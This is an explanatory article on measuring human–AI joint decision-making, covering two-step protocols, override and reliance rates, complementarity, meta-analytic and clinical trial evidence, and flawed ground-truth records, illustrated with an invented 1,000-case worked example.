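# Measuring how well people and AI decide together: transparency, override rates and the wellbeing of decision-makers

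## The decision set-up and what makes a measure valid

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. A judge deciding on bail sees a risk score, a radiologist sees findings flagged by software on a scan, and a caseworker in child protection or a benefits office sees a classification beside the file. The law sometimes requires human oversight, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, in the hope that the person will catch the system's mistakes.

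Establishing whether that hope comes true is harder than establishing whether the AI is accurate. An accurate system does little good if the person ignores it, and a person who follows every recommendation adds only delay. Researchers and employers therefore measure how often the pair's final decisions are right, how often the person departs from the recommendation, and how much the work wears the person down. These figures can support different conclusions about the same office in the same month, and some of them do not measure what people think they measure.

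### From case to outcome

For each case, such as a defendant, an X-ray or a claim for benefits, the AI system produces a recommendation, which may be a yes or no, a score or a category. The decision-maker studies the case and the recommendation, then decides. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override. A decision-maker whose job is mainly to check the system's output is usually called a reviewer. In many cases no outcome follows the decision, but in others the defendant later returns to court or stays away, or a biopsy confirms the tumour or rules it out.

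*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) lists what a log can hold for each case: the correct answer, the person's first decision, the AI's prediction, the person's final decision, the person's stated confidence, and timestamps. The software already handles the prediction, the final decision and the timestamps, so storing them takes little extra work. Recording confidence requires an extra question. The correct answer and the first decision are harder to obtain, and most of the useful measures depend on one or both.

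Ground truth is the correct answer, or the record that stands in for it. In bail cases that record is incomplete, because if a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. In medicine the stand-in is often other doctors' opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI tool. They counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. The panel members agreed only weakly with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), partly because the researchers had deliberately picked hard images. A radiologist whom such a study scores as wrong may simply have agreed with the minority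 of the panel.

### Asking for a decision first

If a log records only that the AI recommended detention and the judge detained, we can't tell whether the judge followed the AI or would have detained anyway. The two-step protocol removes this doubt by having the person record a decision before seeing the recommendation, then letting them change it. Psychologists call this design the judge-advisor system, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) contains a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from one to seven. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted, as a check that they had read it. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again.

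Researchers can instead show the recommendation together with the case, which is called the concurrent or one-step design. This yields fewer measures because participants make no first decision, so researchers cannot count changes of mind. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and found that 20 used the two-step protocol or a longer version of it. Only four used the concurrent design, and some of those used both.

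Even the two-step protocol cannot measure reliance in some cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first decision matches the AI's recommendation, nobody can infer reliance, since the person may have relied on the AI or merely held the same view.

### A thousand worked cases

An invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions helps show how the measures differ. Under the two-step protocol, the person decides first and then sees the AI's recommendation. The person's first answer and the AI's recommendation are both right in 740 cases, only the person is right in 60, only the AI in 160, and neither in 40. After seeing the recommendation, the person keeps their answer in 24 of the 60 cases where only they were right, and switches to the AI's answer in 120 of the 160 cases where only the AI was right. When the two agree, the person keeps their first answer.

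| Person's first decision | AI's recommendation | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | 740 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **884** | **116** |

Because there are only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer. They therefore agree at the outset in 780 cases and disagree in 220, and the recommendation makes a difference only in those 220.

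*Beyond AI advice* (2026) splits final accuracy in the same way, into cases where both are right, cases where the person rightly rejects the advice, and cases where the person rightly takes it. Here that is 740 + 24 + 120 = 884. The paper's model calculates the size of the first group by multiplying the person's accuracy by the AI's, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. The invented person is right at first in 800 cases and the AI in 900, so independence would give 720 cases with both right and 20 with both wrong. The table has 740 and 40, so they are both wrong twice as often as expected by chance, and in those cases neither can correct the other.

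The rule that people never change an answer the AI agrees with is a mild simplification. In the two-step half of Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists revised 70 of their 10,560 first diagnoses, and at least 65 of those revisions were in cases where the AI had contradicted them.

If an office showed the recommendation at once and reached the same final decisions, and the correct answers were known, its log would show 860 right recommendations followed, 76 wrong ones followed, 24 wrong ones overridden and 40 right ones overridden. Nobody could tell from the log that the person would have got 740 of the 860 right alone and needed the AI to correct the other 120. Nor could anyone tell that 36 of the 76 wrong recommendations followed had replaced a right answer, while the other 40 had matched an answer that was already wrong.

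### What the protocol does to the decision

That comparison assumed that people decide alike under both designs, but their decisions differ slightly. Fogliato and colleagues assigned 11 of their radiologists to see the AI's findings at once and eight to commit to their own diagnoses before seeing them. Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. These figures understate the difference, because most of the 33 possible findings were absent from most dogs, and it is easy to agree that a finding is absent. Where the AI had flagged a finding, the one-step group marked it as present 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%. After seeing the AI's findings, the two-step group revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI differed. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

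With only 19 participants, these estimates are rough, and the study could not detect small differences in accuracy (91% against 90%). The direction of the results does match the earlier experiments that *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises. People who see the AI's advice first tend to anchor on it and follow its errors, while experts who decide first tend to disregard the advice even when the AI is more accurate.

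Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial of both orders with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. Chance could explain that gap, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the part that covered the final diagnosis and next steps. The other group's initial answers averaged 75%, which the researchers used as their baseline for physicians without AI.

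The trial also revealed a problem that older systems did not have. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the model's opinion, despite instructions to form it independently. A two-step log depends on keeping the steps separate, but with a conversational system the first decision can affect the recommendation.

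In a third arrangement, the person chooses whether to see the AI's answer. In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. In half of the trials, the AI's answer appeared only if they pressed a key, which they did about 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably from trials where the answer was always on screen. In most of the on-demand trials, participants never saw the AI's answer and so could not override it, which anyone counting overrides needs to take into account.

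A figure from a two-step experiment describes people who have already committed to an answer, so it applies only loosely to a workplace where people see the score before they read the file. Caution is also needed because 20 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 experiments recruited lay people, many for tasks outside their expertise.

### Four questions to ask of any measure

To judge whether a measure is valid, we can ask whether it captures what its name refers to, whether it changes when the quality of the decisions changes, whether anyone can compute it from existing data, and whether people behave differently once they know someone is watching it.

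The opening question tests construct validity, the degree to which a figure measures the thing it is named after. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways for a measure to fall short. It may cover only part of the thing, typically the part that AI makes easier, or it may pick up something else, as when a grader rewards fluent prose that a language model supplied. The worked cases illustrate the second problem. The final decision matches the recommendation in 936 of 1,000 cases, but in 780 of those the person had reached the same answer before seeing the recommendation. A manager might well report the matches as 94% reliance on the AI, although most of them are cases where the person and the AI agreed independently.

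A measure's validity is a matter of degree and depends on how the measure is used. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists components of validity that the researchers Jacobs and Wallach distinguish, including whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of its subject, correlates with other measures of the same thing, and predicts what it should. For example, an agreement rate may work well for detecting that reviewers have stopped overriding anything but be useless for grading their judgement.

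A measure can also be accurately named and still fail to reflect the quality of decisions. Suppose the person in the worked cases grows more stubborn, keeping 20 more right answers of their own but also rejecting 20 more right recommendations. Agreement with the AI drops from 936 cases to 896, while the number of right final decisions stays at 884. The override rate, which rises as agreement falls, would also change without any change in the number of right decisions.

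The choice of measure often depends on what data is available. A court can readily count its overrides, but not the detained defendants who would have returned to court if released. Lee suggests that when outcomes are late or expensive to obtain, organisations check a sample of cases or use signals such as how often people disagree with the AI or escalate a case. Sampling is better, because a count of disagreements again leaves doubt about what the figure means.

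The last question concerns reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by being measured. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), which hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images, first on their own and then with an AI recommendation in view. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who got a second job at double pay. The evaluator saw only final accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. All the workers knew what the evaluator would see, and that the evaluator had been told to judge by expected accuracy alone.

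Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right, and they became no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Telling workers that the evaluator had been assured of their strong track record did not help. Their worry about being judged for relying on the AI was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, with payment that depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with, and they marked someone down slightly more for adopting three recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

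Participants in the experiment sorted pictures for ten dollars, which is very different from setting bail. Almog draws a comparison with a judge whose low override rate is visible to colleagues, but the experiment cannot show how large the effect would be in a courtroom, or even its direction. An employer who frowned on overrides might well push people towards the AI. The experiment does establish that displaying a reliance figure can make decisions worse, even when the instructions say that only accuracy counts. This is a fair example of why consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a measure, needs examining. *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, includes it among the things to examine.

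### One map of the measures

Lee's appendix defines more than two dozen measures and sorts them into four families.

| Family | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | What happened? | Accuracy of the final decisions; gain over the person alone or the AI alone |
| Reliance and interaction | How was the AI used? | Wrong recommendations accepted; frequency and timing of overrides |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right answers spoiled after AI advice; near-misses; decisions later reversed |
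| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Match between confidence and correctness; whether skills last and transfer |

The grouping is a proposal in a short conference paper, and Lee calls it "a starting point rather than a finalized standard". Its families overlap. ChangedToWrong, in the reliance family, and AI-harm, in the safety family, both count the cases in which a right first decision became a wrong final one. In the worked cases each comes to 36 in 1,000. An organisation that reported both would be giving the same result twice, though it would look like two pieces of evidence. The grouping is still useful for spotting gaps. For example, a dashboard that shows only accuracy and override rates leaves two of the four families empty.

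None of the paper's measures concerns the decision-maker's wellbeing. Workload appears only as a condition that affects how people rely on AI, and burnout does not appear at all. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a list of measures from a working group at a seminar in summer 2025. The group sorted them into measures of the organisation, the people doing the oversight, the AI system, and the tools that support them. For the people, it listed knowledge, motivation, efficiency and cognitive load. Cognitive load covers strain during the work, but the list does not include burnout. Burnout did come up elsewhere at the seminar, when participants asked to invent dystopian television plots described a border agent who was burning out and whose job AI had reduced to a formality.

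## Whether the person and the AI decide better together

An office can compare its final decisions with three baselines: what the person would have decided alone, what the AI would have decided alone, and the better of their two answers in each case. In the worked cases, the first baseline is the person's first decisions and the second is the AI's recommendations. The third baseline counts a case as right if either the person or the AI was right, so only the 40 cases where both were wrong count as wrong.

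| Baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | Accuracy together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 88.4% | +8.4 points |
| AI alone | 90% | 88.4% | −1.6 points |
| Better answer in each case | 96% | 88.4% | −7.6 points |

The AI cut errors from 200 to 116, as the first row shows. But the office could have got down to 100 by leaving the person out, as the second row shows.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and an improvement on both the person and the AI "human–AI synergy". The more common name for the latter is complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property of the team's loss, which here is simply its error rate:

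L(together) < min(L(person), L(AI))

In the worked cases, the team fails because its error rate of 0.116 is not below 0.100. A team at 0.101 would also fail and one at 0.099 would pass, so it helps to report the size of the gap along with the verdict. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) require only that the team improve on the AI working alone. Their definition is equivalent to the one used here when the AI is more accurate than the person.

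Schoeffer and colleagues' equations also show that, when there are only two possible answers, a person improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, and overriding a right one removes one. The difference between the team's number of correct decisions and the AI's is therefore the number of good overrides minus the number of bad ones, here 24 − 40 = −16. Getting more than half right becomes harder as the AI improves, because fewer of its recommendations are wrong.

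The right baseline depends on what the office could do instead. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation. If a judge must decide on bail, comparing the judge using the tool with the judge alone shows whether the tool is worth having. Comparison with the AI alone is still informative because it shows that keeping the judge leads to 16 extra errors in 1,000 cases, which can be weighed against whatever else a human decision is thought to secure.

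The gap in the third row is called regret. Lee treats the 96% as a reference point rather than a target, because nobody knows whose answer is right when the decision is made. The 7.6 points come from 36 cases where the person gave up a right answer and 40 where the person rejected a right recommendation, and these two kinds of error need different remedies. The other 40 errors do not count towards regret, because both the person and the AI were wrong. With more than two options, even the 96% would not be a strict upper limit, because a doctor who reads an AI's wrong diagnosis may be reminded of a third disease that neither had proposed.

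### What the pooled experiments found

Up to 2024 the best evidence was Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The analysis used 370 effect sizes expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small-sample correction. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The worked cases follow this pattern too.

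Results varied widely around these averages, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to defer to it. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, beating both their own score and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, but the arithmetic of overrides would also push the results in this direction.

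The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, the pair did better by 0.19, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Decisions about bail, diagnosis and benefits are choices among fixed options. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human had the final say, as a judge or doctor does, but many participants were students or online workers.

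In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this picture is too gloomy. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical experiment gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback. Synergy tended to be higher with feedback (0.12) than without it (−0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI also gave explanations (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

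The idea is plausible, since people can hardly learn when to distrust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. But the evidence is thin. Only 24 effect sizes combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment had varied feedback while holding the rest constant. The idea is also of limited use to the offices that most need it. Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps when it is prompt and accurate, but a caseworker may wait years to learn how a case turned out, or never find out.

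*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a larger follow-up that covers generative AI, which was rare in the first analysis. The researchers used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and they intend to update the results as new studies appear. The October 2026 release pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). These results are similar to those of the first analysis, although almost all the studies are different.

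The automation is a reason for some caution, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Small experiments also reported larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. Perhaps more importantly, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so for the rest, nobody can tell whether the person improved on the AI's results or made them worse.

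### Trials with physicians

Most of the recent trials with professionals are in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Physicians with a language model scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

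Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to that result, and their physicians did improve with the AI, whether they saw its opinion first or second. They report that the AI alone scored 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, based on 30 sampled answers. Both figures are above the better group's 85%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial leaves open whether physicians and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

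Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, with 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The benefit from AI was large, but clinicians using it still trailed GPT-5 alone by about as much as they had gained. In 178 cases the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician accepted the correction in only 85 of them.

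The gain over unaided clinicians would probably be smaller in a hospital, because the comparison group could not look anything up. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, imposed the same restriction. In their study, 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and listed the right diagnosis in 74.6% of cases with an AI assistant and 62.3% without. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

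Bentegeac and colleagues' trial also shows a weakness in using the two-step protocol to set a baseline. Clinicians in the AI group answered once before seeing the AI's suggestion, and only 25.4% of those first answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw any AI. Some of the gap may be chance, but people may also try less hard when they know help is coming. The clinicians gained 32 percentage points over their own first answers, but 20 over the separate group.

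In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. Some of this gain may have come from physicians trying less hard the first time or from looking at the case again, rather than from the suggestions. Everett and colleagues' 75% baseline has the same weakness, and so would the 80% in the worked cases if it had come from a real office.

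In other studies, AI advice did not clearly improve decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard output on radiology cases scored 5 points higher than those without advice, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure, but using it did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work, so that the AI reads the scans it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The 2026 meta-analysis offers some support, since experiments that divided tasks between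 people and AI showed more synergy, though the researchers regard that comparison as exploratory.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, tried to pool the medical evidence available by June 2025 and found ten eligible studies. Only two reported diagnostic accuracy in a form that could be compared. Their combined estimate favoured clinicians with AI by a ratio of 1.59, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, was too wide to show whether AI improved or reduced accuracy. Trials published since then have narrowed the uncertainty about whether AI helps physicians on written cases, but none of those described here shows physicians with AI clearly outperforming the AI alone.

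### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

All these comparisons count every error equally. Suppose two child-protection teams each make 116 errors in 1,000 cases, so both are 88.4% accurate, but the first team mostly misses harms and the second mostly raises false alarms. A missed harm leaves a child in danger, while a false alarm puts a family through an unnecessary investigation. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first team does far worse than the second.

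| Team | Missed harms | False alarms | Errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 100 | 116 | 16 × 10 + 100 = 260 |
| B | 60 | 56 | 116 | 60 × 10 + 56 = 656 |

Weighting can also reverse the comparison with the AI. Suppose the AI alone makes 100 errors, 40 of them missed harms and 60 false alarms, for a weighted total of 460. Both teams are less accurate than the AI, but Team A does much less harm and Team B does much more. The factor of ten is a value judgement, and an office should settle it before seeing the results. In this example, any factor above one ranks Team A ahead of Team B.

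An intervention may also raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more often, without making them any better at telling good advice from bad, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. If the person in the worked cases stopped reading the files and accepted every recommendation, accuracy would rise from 88.4% to 90%, but the office would lose the 24 catches that justified having a reviewer.

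Cusacovich and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden harm. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Physicians who could not see it did so in 38.8% of cases, so much of the agreement would have occurred anyway. The difference could be due to chance in a study of this size, but a 12-point gain in overall accuracy would not have revealed it.

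### When the record measures something else

Weighting errors assumes that someone can tell which decisions were errors. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) argues that the records used for this often measure something other than what the decision-maker was trying to judge. Its main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Nobody has a complete record of abuse and neglect, so the tool's developers had it predict whether a child would be placed in foster care within two years. The workers were concerned with the child's safety in the near term, and said this was partly why they overrode the tool.

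Suppose a tool rates a child as low risk, but a worker investigates because the child is in immediate danger, and the child is never placed in foster care. If an evaluator uses placement to score the decision, the tool was right and the worker was wrong to reject its recommendation. The evaluator would call this under-reliance and might recommend training the worker to trust the tool more. Guerdan and colleagues give a similar example from the courts, where judges sometimes consider young defendants less culpable and so release them even when a tool rates them as likely to be rearrested.

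A few such errors can change the verdict. In the worked cases, the person rejected 40 recommendations that were recorded as right. If the record were wrong about just nine of them, the final decisions would be right in 893 cases and the AI in 891, so a team that had failed the test of complementarity would pass it. Evaluators also cannot assume that mistakes in the record cancel out. For example, an AI trained to predict foster-care placement has an advantage when evaluators also use placement to score it.

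The decision can also change the outcome. An investigation may connect a family with help that keeps the child safe at home, and a good decision then looks like a false alarm in the record. Selective labels are a further problem. These problems affect accuracy, regret, weighted cost and any count of over- or under-reliance, because each requires first marking decisions right or wrong.

Laboratory experiments often avoid this difficulty by asking people to predict house prices or identify forest cover from images, tasks with fairly clear answers. Guerdan and colleagues warn that measures developed on such tasks may fail in real offices. Medical vignettes are partly open to judgement. Everett and colleagues' graders had a predefined answer only for the final diagnosis and judged the rest themselves, although they agreed closely with one another and did not know which answers came from an AI.

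Guerdan and colleagues propose that researchers spell out their assumptions at three stages: how a recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters, what the model predicts, and what evaluators score the decisions against. An office using a tool like Allegheny's could act on this by asking experienced workers to judge a sample of past cases for near-term safety, without showing them the score or the later placement. The workers would disagree about some cases, as the veterinary radiologists did, but they would be answering the question the original worker faced.

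## Reliance measured case by case

Even if the office is satisfied that its record of right answers is sound, it still has to sort the 116 errors in the worked cases. The person gave up a right answer in 36 of them, rejected a right recommendation in 40, and in the other 40 both the person and the AI were wrong from the start. Researchers would mostly agree that this person sometimes relied on the AI too much and sometimes too little, but they disagree about which cases to count and what to divide by. Depending on the definition, the over-reliance rate for these 1,000 cases ranges from 3.6% to 76%.

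### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

The person's first decision, the AI's recommendation and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling them. In the traditional view, accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance, whatever the first decision was. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers only cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, because the person's choice between the two answers matters in those cases. The dominance view, from a group led by Federico Cabitza in Milan, concerns the technology's influence on the person and whether that influence does good or harm.

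| First decision | Recommendation | Final decision | Worked cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 740 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 24 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
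| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 36 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 120 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
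| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The labels conflict most sharply in the last row, where both the person and the AI were wrong from the start. Under the traditional view these 40 cases are over-reliance, although the person would have made the same mistakes without the AI. The appropriateness view leaves them out. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence* (2026), keep the dominance label and link the pattern to complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that usually works. These cases don't belong in a count of the errors the AI caused, but an office that employs the person to catch the AI's errors has reason to count them, because the person missed all 40.

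"Over-reliance" also has a different meaning in the dominance view. It refers to any switch to the AI's side, wise or not, so the 120 switches that corrected a mistake are called "beneficial over-reliance". Under the other two views, those switches are the best decisions the person made.

In the traditional column, "appropriate reliance" covers exactly the cases where the final decision was right, so its total of 884 is the same as the accuracy figure.

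### One set of decisions, several rates

The traditional rates divide by the number of wrong or right recommendations:

Over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations = 76 / 100 = 76%

Under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 40 / 900 = 4.4%

An office can calculate both without recording a first decision, provided it knows the right answers. The appropriateness view has a pair of rates that do require one. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance covers those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

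Relative AI reliance = switched to the AI's right answer / (switched + did not switch) = 120 / 160 = 75%

Relative self-reliance = kept their own right answer / (kept + gave up) = 24 / 60 = 40%

The ideal is 100% on both measures. Someone who always switches gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches gets the reverse, so neither figure means much without the other.

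The reliance level is the share of all initial disagreements in which the person ended up with the AI's answer, here (120 + 36) / 220 = 70.9%. It is useful for judging the other two rates. A person who switched in 70.9% of disagreements by drawing lots would average 70.9% on relative AI reliance and 29.1% on relative self-reliance. The person in the worked cases managed 75% and 40%, which is better than drawing lots, but not by much. (Signal detection measures, which come up later, separate the same two things: willingness to switch and skill at telling when to.)

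Papers also differ in the denominators they use for over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their text as accepting wrong advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only the cases where people gave up a right answer. It divides that count by all initial disagreements, while other researchers divide by all cases.

| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
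|---|---|---|
| All wrong recommendations; all right recommendations | 76 / 100 = 76% | 40 / 900 = 4.4% |
| Only those where the other party was right; only those where the person was wrong | 36 / 60 = 60% | 40 / 160 = 25% |
| All initial disagreements | 36 / 220 = 16.4% | 40 / 220 = 18.2% |
| All cases | 36 / 1,000 = 3.6% | 40 / 1,000 = 4.0% |

In the top row, over-reliance looks 17 times as common as under-reliance, and in the bottom two rows it is slightly less common. The gap in the top row is so large mostly because the AI is rarely wrong, so the over-reliance rate is calculated from only a few wrong recommendations. The person in that row would have made fewer errors by accepting every recommendation, but a reader who sees only "76% over-reliance" might conclude that the person should override more often.

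Three other measures appear often in this literature:

- The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the recommendation, here 93.6%.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. With two possible answers it equals the reliance level.
- The weight of advice is how far the person moved towards the AI's figure, divided by how far apart they were at first. A doctor who puts a risk at 20%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25.

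Unlike the other three measures, accuracy after initial disagreement depends on who was right. The person reached the right answer in 144 of the 220 disagreements (65.5%). Following the AI every time would have given the right answer in 160 (72.7%).

### Hindsight and good judgement

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to scoring reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. For example, a doctor who has no strong view and sees nothing unusual in a patient's file might accept a recommendation from a tool that is right nine times in ten. If the recommendation proves wrong, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance and gives a better score to a doctor who overrode the tool on a whim and happened to be right, even though accepting the recommendation would be the right choice in nine out of ten similar cases.

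Guo and colleagues point out that hindsight scoring can also lead researchers to contradictory advice. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, the obvious conclusion is that they should follow the AI more. Yet researchers who count errors in the usual way often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, and conclude that people should follow the AI less. The worked cases show this pattern. Hindsight scoring also treats all mistakes alike, whether the person's answer and the AI's were about equally likely to be right or one was clearly more likely.

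They instead use four scores to compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and, in each case, must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's.

| Score | How to find it | Worked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always use the person's first answer, or always the AI's, whichever does better overall | 90.0% |
| Benchmark | Choose whichever answer is more likely to be right in each case, given the information | 96.0% |
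| Best score at the observed reliance level | Make the same number of switches as the person did, but in the best cases | 95.6% |
| Actual score | Count the person's right final decisions | 88.4% |

The benchmark of 96% holds only if the available information could identify the better answer every time. In that case, the ideal decision-maker would accept the AI's answer in 160 of the 220 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 72.7%. Guo and colleagues call reliance above the appropriate level over-reliance and reliance below it under-reliance. At 70.9%, the person under-relies by four cases.

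The third score is based on an ideal decision-maker who has to accept the AI's answer exactly 156 times, as the person did. This decision-maker accepts it only in cases where the AI was right, which leaves four of the person's wrong answers uncorrected and keeps all 60 of the person's right answers. That gives 740 + 156 + 60 = 956 right decisions.

The gap between the benchmark and the actual score then splits in two. Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each by the distance between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that choosing well between the two answers could add:

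Reliance loss = (96.0 − 95.6) / (96.0 − 90.0) = 0.07

Discrimination loss = (95.6 − 88.4) / (96.0 − 90.0) = 1.20

Discrimination loss can exceed 1 when the person does worse than the baseline, as happened here. On these figures, the person switched about as often as they should have, but often in the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the AI more or to trust it less would achieve little. They would need help recognising which recommendations to doubt.

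An office could use weighted costs like those in the child-protection example as the score instead of accuracy, and the appropriate level of reliance would change with them.

### What the decision-maker could have known

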